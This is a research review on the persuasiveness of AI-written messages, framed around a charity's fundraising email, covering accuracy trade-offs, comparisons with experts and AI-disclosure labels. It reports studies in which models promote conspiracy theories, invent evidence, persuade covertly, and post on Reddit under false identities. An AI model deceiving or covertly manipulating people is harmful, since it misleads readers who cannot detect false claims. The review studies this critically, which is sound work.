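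Conversation made a larger difference than personalisation. A 200-word static message moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversation added 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these advantages as 41% and 52%, though 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their own study was larger.

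A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The comparison with a static message matters more for emails. The paper's supplement reports that, in the experiment that followed up both groups, the effect of conversation fell from 8.80 points to 3.17 and the effect of the static message fell from 6.05 to 3.00, so conversation lost nearly all of its advantage. The estimates after a month are rough, but they don't suggest that the effect of a static message fades faster.

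### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The average rating was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

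The methods that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate:

- With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points on the open models.
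- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower.

The researchers then picked out the conversations that combined the most persuasive conditions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

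The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state correctly. If so, the fundraiser can replace an invented figure with a real one without making the message much less persuasive, but asking for "lots of evidence" will give them more figures to check.

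The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also has exceptions. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

### Telling the model to stay accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that whether a model becomes less persuasive when told to avoid false claims depends on what it is arguing for. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

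Belief rose by 11.9 points when the ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. A version without safeguards gave similar results. The researchers then added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6, roughly two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments. The share of clearly false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

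Part of this drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the remaining conversations, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which researchers call paltering. The food bank could do the same by writing "We nearly closed last winter," which might be true and still mislead a donor if the charity has since built up large reserves.

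The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points, and under 4% of its claims were false. Of the three models that promoted the theories, Claude had the largest effect and the lowest share of false claims, so here too more false claims did not mean more persuasion.

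The two groups' findings are consistent if false claims matter mainly when true ones are scarce. Most political positions have some real evidence behind them, so invented evidence adds little. A false conspiracy theory has much less, so a model that has to be accurate soon runs short of evidence. This is my interpretation, and neither team tested it directly. It suggests that an instruction to stay accurate would hardly weaken an honest appeal from the food bank, and would most weaken a claim such as the Friday closure, which no true evidence supports. The instruction doesn't replace checking, because some false claims got through even in that experiment, and a model can't be accurate about finances it has never seen.

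Readers are unlikely to check the claims themselves. In the first of the four experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). When the researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell below its starting level, but a donor who gets a misleading email will usually get no correction.

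### What this means for the four categories

These results support logical argumentation most, particularly giving reasons and evidence. The results don't cover the smaller features that Duerr and Gloor put in that category, such as hedges and the words "if" and "then". A model following the information prompt also adds claims, which may or may not improve the logic.

Studies give weaker support for appeals to trustworthiness. Personalisation, which is close to what Duerr and Gloor call personal congruence, had a small effect. In the single-message study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of emotional words did not predict how persuasive a model's messages were. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two studies of conversations about charitable giving, in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.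 Of these findings, this is the closest to the food bank's case, and it suggests that a warmer email may leave the donor feeling better about the charity without giving more. By contrast, *I understand your perspective* (2026) cites a study in which people found arguments most persuasive when they combined facts with signs of trust, support and status. However, those people were rating the arguments, and a reader can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their mind.

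For benevolence, the norms prompt is evidence against the effectiveness of social proof, at least when a model uses it in a political conversation. None of these studies isolated the effect of scarcity or regulatory fit, so they can't show whether a deadline makes an appeal more persuasive.

Linguistic appropriacy, which centers on matching a message's style to its reader, is mostly untested. In the single-message study, coherence, staying on topic and arguing the intended side of the issue predicted persuasion, but length, readability and variety of vocabulary did not. Fluency seems to be a minimum standard that every leading model now meets, so more polishing may not help. But the researchers looked for these patterns after the experiment and did not vary the features one at a time. They also did not match messages to readers by style.

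Most of this evidence comes from conversations, and a 200-word email is too short for 22 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies only in conversations, so a story might still work better than a list of facts in the food bank's email.

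## Do model-written messages change minds?

People who read a persuasive message by a language model usually move a few points towards its position. It is less clear whether a person would have written a more persuasive one, and whether the effect holds when recipients aren't paid to read. Researchers have run many experiments on the first question but only a few on the second.

### Short messages about policy

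Bai, Voelkel, Willer and colleagues at Stanford tested static messages in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Across three experiments, 4,829 people read either a neutral text or a message in favour of a policy, such as a carbon tax or an assault weapons ban. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or laypeople wrote the messages, which were about as long as a short email. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100. The models' messages raised support more than the neutral text did, and about as much as the laypeople's messages.

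Other tests suggest the rough size of such effects. The static messages that Hackenburg's team tested in 2025 moved readers by about 6 points. People in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, according to PsyPost (2026).

Laypeople are a weak comparison group, though. A professional fundraiser might well write more persuasive appeals than either a layperson or GPT-3.5, but the Stanford team did not test one. Newer models might also be more persuasive than GPT-3.5, but probably not by much, since model size has had little effect on how persuasive static messages are.

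### Ten cents for charity

People can support a policy in a survey without spending any money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations as well as opinions. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person read six social media posts of up to 280 characters, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. They also rated how persuasive each post was and marked it "like", "neutral" or "dislike". GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, but participants did not know this.

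Each set of three contained a generic post, a personalised one and a falsely personalised one. The writers aimed each personalised post at one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. A falsely personalised post was aimed at somebody quite different from the reader, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal meant for young, secular, left-wing women.

The model's posts raised more money than the human ones in both experiments. People also engaged with them more and found them more persuasive. Caffier and colleagues point out that the differences in donations were small, and each donation was only a share of ten cents. Personalisation helped in the second experiment, and false personalisation hurt in the first. Both kinds of writer were instructed to avoid false claims, so the model's lead presumably did not come from invented deadlines.

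This design can't show that the model's posts made anyone more generous overall. Each participant saw all six posts on one page and had one small budget, so a good post may have drawn money from the other five charities without increasing the total given. The design is a fair model of a donor choosing between charities, but the food bank's lapsed donor is deciding whether to give at all.

The human writers were not professionals either. In the first experiment they were 16 students trained in behavioural science, and in the second they were laypeople with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. Editors can still learn from the penalty for false personalisation. If a draft wrongly guesses that the donor is religious or has young children, the email may do worse than one that never mentioned religion or children.

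### Seven studies pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that compared models directly with human persuaders. The search ran to May 2025 and found 112 separate records, but only seven studies met the criteria. Most of the others lacked a valid comparison, and four did not report enough statistics. The seven studies provided 12 comparisons, two of them from the Stanford experiments, with 17,422 participants in total.

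The average difference was g = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the models were ahead by about half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of models. Since g here compares two persuaders, a value near zero means they were about equally persuasive, not that neither had any effect.

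The results varied a lot between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which one can write as:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true differences across settings, and s² is the variance that sampling error would typically add. An I² of 76% means that τ² is about three times s². A rough calculation from the interval and I² gives a τ of about 0.11, so the true difference in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2. Whether a model is noticeably better or worse than a person might therefore depend on the persuasive task.

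Hölbling and colleagues looked at three possible reasons the studies' results differed: which model the researchers used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic. None was statistically significant alone. Together they explained 82% of the variance, but with only 12 comparisons, a statistical model that includes three factors will fit fairly well by chance. The factors also overlap. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages and every comparison with Claude used conversation, so these data can't separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of a conversation.

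Seven of the 12 comparisons involved static messages, and none of those used a model later than GPT-4. For email, the meta-analysis mostly shows that a few years ago a model's short message was about as persuasive as an ordinary person's. The donation experiments suggest that models may have become slightly more persuasive than people since then.

### Models against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement with it before and after. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

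The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
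| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from the pooled experiments, while the last comes only from the experiment with the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average.

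During about eight hours of coaching, the debaters could practise against the model, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for from 2016 to 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the model about 21p more. The model's prompt included an instruction to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, as the £20 sentence does in the food bank's email. Nobody gave the canvassers that strategy, so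 part of the gap may be due to the prompt rather than the model's general skill.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of fractions of a pound may be poor evidence about real donations. The participants had also only just received the money. In its earlier work for the charity, the canvassing firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and giving that much is a much harder decision than giving away 21p of a windfall.

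Most of the effect on opinions did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months on. The remaining 1.9 points count against a common worry about such experiments, that participants just say what the researchers want to hear.

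### What happens when the model has to be brief

The models' lead depended on how much they could write. An unrestricted model answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues held some models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. These restricted models tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with plausible values from −1.7 to 1.6) and did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted models. They made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted models.

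An email's recipient doesn't see how long it took to write, so only the limit on length matters for the food bank. Over six or so replies, an unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words and a restricted one about 350. The email might have 200, which leaves a model little room to use the advantage that let it beat the experts. It may still write about as well as they do, and so better than most people. But the human persuaders in the experiment had to write every reply live and could not paste in prepared text, so a fundraiser with an afternoon to spare can do better than they did.

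The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence suggests that a moderate cut in length does little harm. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, researchers told a model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. The model's side of the conversation shrank from 1,226 words to 588, and from about 26 claims to 18. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, not detectably less than with the longer version. Leaving out facts did weaken the effect. But 588 words is almost three times as long as the email, and messages shorter than that may be less persuasive.

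It is also unclear why the number of claims should matter. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it correlated closely with persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and they offer several explanations. Each claim might add a little. More claims might raise the chance of including the one argument a particular person responds to. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as readers who aren't thinking hard do in the elaboration likelihood model. If the second explanation is right, a short email could still work well, because a fundraiser who knows the donor could pick the right argument and leave out the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the models' lead may not hold against someone the audience already trusts, since all the persuaders they studied were strangers to the people they talked to.

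Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

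### Eight weeks with a chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

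Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equaled 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open conversation of that kind.

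The hidden arguments may have been weak, or people may rarely have seen them because they rarely raised the topic. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) offers some evidence for the first explanation. In that study, a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. People picked a sponsored product about 61% of the time when the model could persuade freely, but 41% when it was instructed to conceal what it was doing. A model that has to hide its purpose can't argue very forcefully. That drop is much smaller than the one in the field experiment, though, so low exposure probably mattered there too.

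Neither condition in the field experiment is much like a fundraising email. The email is open about its purpose, as the single conversation was, but the donor can leave it unread. Its average effect is very roughly the effect on a reader multiplied by the share of recipients who read it. If the email moves its readers by 6 points and a quarter of the recipients read it, the average recipient moves by 1.5 points. Even this estimate assumes readers at home pay as much attention as paid participants do.

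### Where are the effects in the real world?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if models were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, but they lost heavily and fell short of their polls in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% responded, and only 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

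Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the model as a trusted source. Others accept much of this. Simon says the difficult part is getting someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that 14 minutes of sustained engagement is hard to get outside a paid survey.

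However, the election evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a video made with AI is different from an argument written by a language model. The 1.7% figure means little without the response rate for texts from human volunteers. CBS News also reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns were using AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. The influence operations are better evidence, but they mainly show that fluent text doesn't attract an audience by itself.

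In at least one case, model-written messages have also changed minds outside a paid study. Linch reports that researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. A written comment is more like an email than a long chat is, and these readers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. But they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, which few people do when they open their inbox. Some of the comments also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

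Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since people who misuse AI persuasion will also deceive. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and guesses that current models are between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention.

Another answer to Tadepalli is that models don't need enormous effects to be worth using. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of reaching people in its estimates. Simon reports the result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, against $100 with traditional campaign methods, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026)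 reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though the participants had agreed to pay attention.

The absence of dramatic effects is to be expected if most model-written messages replace messages that people would have written anyway. If a charity switches from its own appeals to AI drafts of about the same quality, it saves time, and its donors behave much as they did before. The change would not be visible in donation totals, or in election results if a political campaign did the same.

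### What the fundraiser can expect

It is well established that a static message written by a model can shift readers' stated views by a few points, and that models write such messages about as well as ordinary people do. It is not known whether a model's short email is more persuasive than an experienced fundraiser's. Models are also well established to be more persuasive than experts in long text conversations, but only with paid volunteers, and most of the effect disappears within a year. There is very little evidence about behaviour outside studies, and none of these experiments sent a real appeal to donors and counted the donations.

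A small average effect doesn't make a false claim harmless. If the food bank sends the Friday deadline to 10,000 people and 1% of them give £20 because of it, the charity has raised £2,000 from 100 people by telling them something untrue. The average effect would be only 20p per recipient.

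## Does it matter to readers that AI helped write a message?

In most experiments on short messages, researchers didn't tell readers who had written the text. But the food bank's donor sees a familiar name at the bottom of the email and judges its claims partly by that name. If the fundraiser adds that AI helped, the donor learns something new about who wrote it. Readers seem to think less of people who say they used AI, but there is weaker evidence that they find the message less persuasive.

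### A label on a workplace email

*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) tested a label disclosing AI help on emails at a fictional London marketing agency. In each of four scenarios, an employee asked a colleague for advice and the colleague replied. The researchers varied how helpful and knowledgeable the colleague was, and whether the advice cited evidence or only gave an opinion. Half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off, although people had written all the emails.

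The researchers recruited 308 full-time workers in the UK, the US and Canada and analysed the answers of 232. Participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee was to follow the advice, before and after reading the exchange. The label lowered the average change in these estimates by 7.15 points. The average change was 20.92 points higher with a reliable colleague than with an unreliable one, and 18.70 points higher with a strong argument than with a weak one. The researchers did not detect a change in either effect when the label was present.

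Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared these answers with a model based on Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability a reader should assign to a claim H after receiving a message M:

P(H | M) = P(H) × P(M | H) / [P(H) × P(M | H) + P(not H) × P(M | not H)]

A message is good evidence for a claim if the sender would be much more likely to send it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a food bank urgently needs money, then reads an appeal saying that it does. A reliable charity would have an 80% chance of sending the appeal if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false, while an unreliable one would have an 80% chance either way. A donor who is 90% sure that the food bank is reliable should now think the claim is 75% likely to be true. If an AI label lowers that confidence in the food bank to 70%, the figure should be only 68%.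 The researchers' full model also includes the strength of the argument, and it fitted participants' answers well both with and without the label (R² of about 0.86 in each case).

The 7-point penalty may not apply to the donor, because participants were predicting what somebody else would do, which is closer to rating an email's persuasiveness than to changing one's own mind. A sample of 232 could also be too small to detect a modest change in how readers weigh the sender or the argument.

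### Readers rarely notice the help

The workplace experiment tested a label without any AI help. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models rewrite each one with four different prompts. Then 214 LinkedIn users each rated one original and three rewritten posts from 1 to 5. The posts carried no label, and the users didn't know that AI was involved.

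The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that the rewritten posts would seem more trustworthy and transparent, but they found almost no difference. The rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher on trustworthiness, with plausible values from −0.093 to 0.125, and 0.013 points higher on transparency. When the researchers later asked who had written each post, participants correctly identified 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the rewritten ones. When unsure, they tended to assume that a person had written the post.

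About 94% of people who read a model's policy message in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* also thought a human had written it. People may have become more suspicious since then, but the LinkedIn result suggests that they still can't identify AI-written messages very accurately.

One of the LinkedIn prompts was to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy than posts the model had only refined, although no author had checked the addition. A donor could react the same way to the £20 figure.

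### Labels on policy messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an authorship label changes readers' own opinions. They gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, after correcting factual errors in the messages by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

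The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older participants may be an exception, since they responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. That might matter to a charity with many retired donors, but the researchers checked five participant characteristics and found an effect only for age.

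A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect, and Gallegos and colleagues' data are compatible with an AI label making a message up to 2.9 points less persuasive than a human label would. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used a test designed to rule out effects above a chosen size. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after an unlabelled conversation and 13.1 after a labelled one, and the test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce the chatbot's effect, but the food bank's appeal already makes that intention obvious.

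Some earlier experiments found larger penalties. Rogiers and colleagues describe one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in what researchers measured, since labels seem to lower people's opinion of a source more reliably than they reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) likewise found that explicitly warning people that an AI tended to flatter its users reduced their trust in it slightly but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. The study included 2,610 people.

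### When an AI source helps

An AI label can even make people more receptive. In *Receptive to AI* (2025), Lu, Tormala and Duhachek ran four experiments with 2,116 people, who read arguments against their own views on healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, attributed to either an AI or a human source. Participants saw ChatGPT as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than an expert on healthcare. They were also more open to an argument about vaccines from an AI than from a social media influencer. After reading an argument about gun control, they felt warmer towards their opponents if it was attributed to an AI rather than an advocacy group (40.5 versus 36.0 on a 100-point scale).

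People can be open to an argument without agreeing with it, and the evidence that they also changed their minds is only preliminary. In Walsh's (2025) article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala warns that the same openness could help misinformation spread, because the experiments didn't depend on whether the arguments were accurate.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a related effect in conversation. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another person. A language model wrote all the replies. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people regarding an AI's position as fixed and seeing little point in trying to change it. This probably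 doesn't apply to the food bank's email, since a donor who replies will reach a fundraiser, whose position can change.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when they presented it as an AI than when they presented it as a human, the opposite of what they had expected. Participants' belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points after they discussed it with the chatbot labelled as an AI, and by about 13 points when the chatbot was presented as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The analysis excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This could have biased the comparison, although gender was the only characteristic the researchers checked on which these people differed from the other participants. Boissin and colleagues had earlier used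 a similar method with a wider range of conspiracy theories and found no difference between the labels.

Perceived neutrality may explain much of the conflict, since participants in both studies responded better to the source they thought was less biased. In Lu and colleagues' study, that was the AI, which was compared with human sources including an influencer and an advocacy group. In Ballot and colleagues' study, it was the supposed human. But the studies also differ in topic and date, and public opinion of chatbots may have worsened between them.

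### "AI wrote this" and "I used AI to write this"

The food bank can't gain much from an AI's supposed neutrality. A donor who reads "AI wrote this" may think about what information the AI drew on and whether it is biased. If the fundraiser writes "I used AI to write this", the donor is still judging a person who wants a donation, and now wonders why that person needed help and how much care they took.

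Readers tend to react unfavourably when they learn that AI helped write a message. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. In these experiments, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned of AI grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still declined when the disclosure mentioned that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only done the proofreading.

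Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), attributes the loss of trust to three impressions: that using AI departs from normal practice, that the person is less committed to the work, and that the result is less authentically theirs. None of these is about whether the text is true. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which readers trusted the text just as much after learning of AI use, but saw its creator as less qualified and less hard-working.

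The amount of help and the kind of message also matter. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) showed 261 people in Japan texts that a model had written, then told them that AI had produced or edited between 0% and 100% of the sentences. Their opinion of the author fell more as the stated share rose. Trust and warmth fell most for personal messages, such as letters of thanks or encouragement. Many participants accepted light assistance, but one doubted the sincerity of an apology letter described as only 10% AI. Another said it was unclear whether the author had "actually verified that information", which is a reasonable worry about the food bank's draft.

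A short label doesn't settle that worry. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites research suggesting that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI produced the whole text without human supervision. The label would give donors a false impression of an email that the fundraiser had checked line by line.

### Borrowing the sender's credibility

A donor believes that £20 feeds a family for a week largely because a food bank ought to know its own costs. If a model supplied the figure, the donor is relying on a check the food bank may never have made. The sender's name is therefore part of what makes the message persuasive. In the workplace experiment, the colleague's reliability mattered almost three times as much as the ChatGPT label.

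A human sender may also add credibility that a model's text lacks. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies in which readers rated AI-written health corrections as stronger than human ones in logic and emotional appeal but weaker in source credibility. The food bank's name can make a draft more credible whether or not the draft is accurate. Because the model has no reputation with donors, only the food bank will lose their trust if the Friday deadline turns out to be false.

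The fundraiser also has to weigh the harm of disclosing against the risk of being exposed. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party reveals the AI use than when the sender discloses it. If the fundraiser loses D by disclosing and E by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is p, then staying silent has the lower expected loss whenever p is below D/E. If exposure does twice as much harm as disclosure, for example, silence is better for the fundraiser unless the chance of exposure is above 50%, and readers who can barely recognise AI help are unlikely to expose one ordinary email. Self-interest will therefore often favour saying nothing, which leaves the question of whether the fundraiser ought to disclose anyway.

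### Is there a moral duty to disclose?

Apart from any legal duty to label AI content, there is a moral case for disclosure. Readers assume that a person wrote the message, and a sender who knows this and says nothing benefits from a mistaken belief. If donors would also trust the fundraiser less after learning about the AI, then the information evidently matters to them, and it would be odd to treat their likely disapproval as a reason to withhold it.

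Readers also want to know more often than writers want to tell them. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 Americans a scenario from either the reader's or the writer's side. Writers had about 80% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. Both thought it more necessary when the writer used the AI's text almost unchanged or could not have produced something similar alone. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary but writers thought it less so. The researchers estimated that the gap almost disappeared when the writer had steered the AI closely. The scenarios covered writing such as applications, tutorials and blog posts, so opinions about fundraising could differ.

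Some critics think disclosure would not be enough. A commentary published by the US National Education Policy Center argues that sending people synthetic text is rude even if it says what the sender wants to say, partly because readers lose the sender's voice. On this view, a donor who receives a warm note deserves some of the fundraiser's own attention.

The case against a general duty to disclose AI help is that readers may not need to know about it if a person has reviewed the message. Organisations have long sent letters drafted by someone other than the signatory, and donors rely on the signatory to stand behind the contents, not to have written each sentence. If the fundraiser has checked the claims and means what the email says, it may do no harm that a donor wrongly believes the fundraiser drafted it. This argument is weaker for AI than for a human assistant, because readers may expect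 a human assistant's help but not an AI's. It also depends on careful review, since approving a draft after a quick glance doesn't show that the fundraiser endorses it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) raises the further problem that AI help can mislead readers about the sender.

Under a voluntary disclosure norm, honest senders also lose trust and others have a reason to conceal their AI use, as Schilke and Reimann point out. Labelling some messages can also make the rest look more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites this effect for credibility warnings, where it persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy. An experiment on Airbnb profiles, described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), suggests that AI use in some messages can also make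 readers suspicious of others. Readers trusted profiles equally when they thought people had written all of them or had AI help with all of them, but when they believed the set was mixed, they had less trust in any profile that seemed formulaic. A disclosure norm that everyone followed would avoid some of these problems.

On balance, the arguments support a duty to disclose AI help that depends on what the message implies about its author. A fundraiser who has checked and rewritten an ordinary appeal has little reason to mention the AI. But one who adds "I sat down last night to write to you" above a model's text has told the donor something false. Model-drafted letters of apology and condolence come close to doing the same even without such a sentence, because much of their value lies in the sender's effort. If a donor asks whether AI was used, the fundraiser should answer truthfully.

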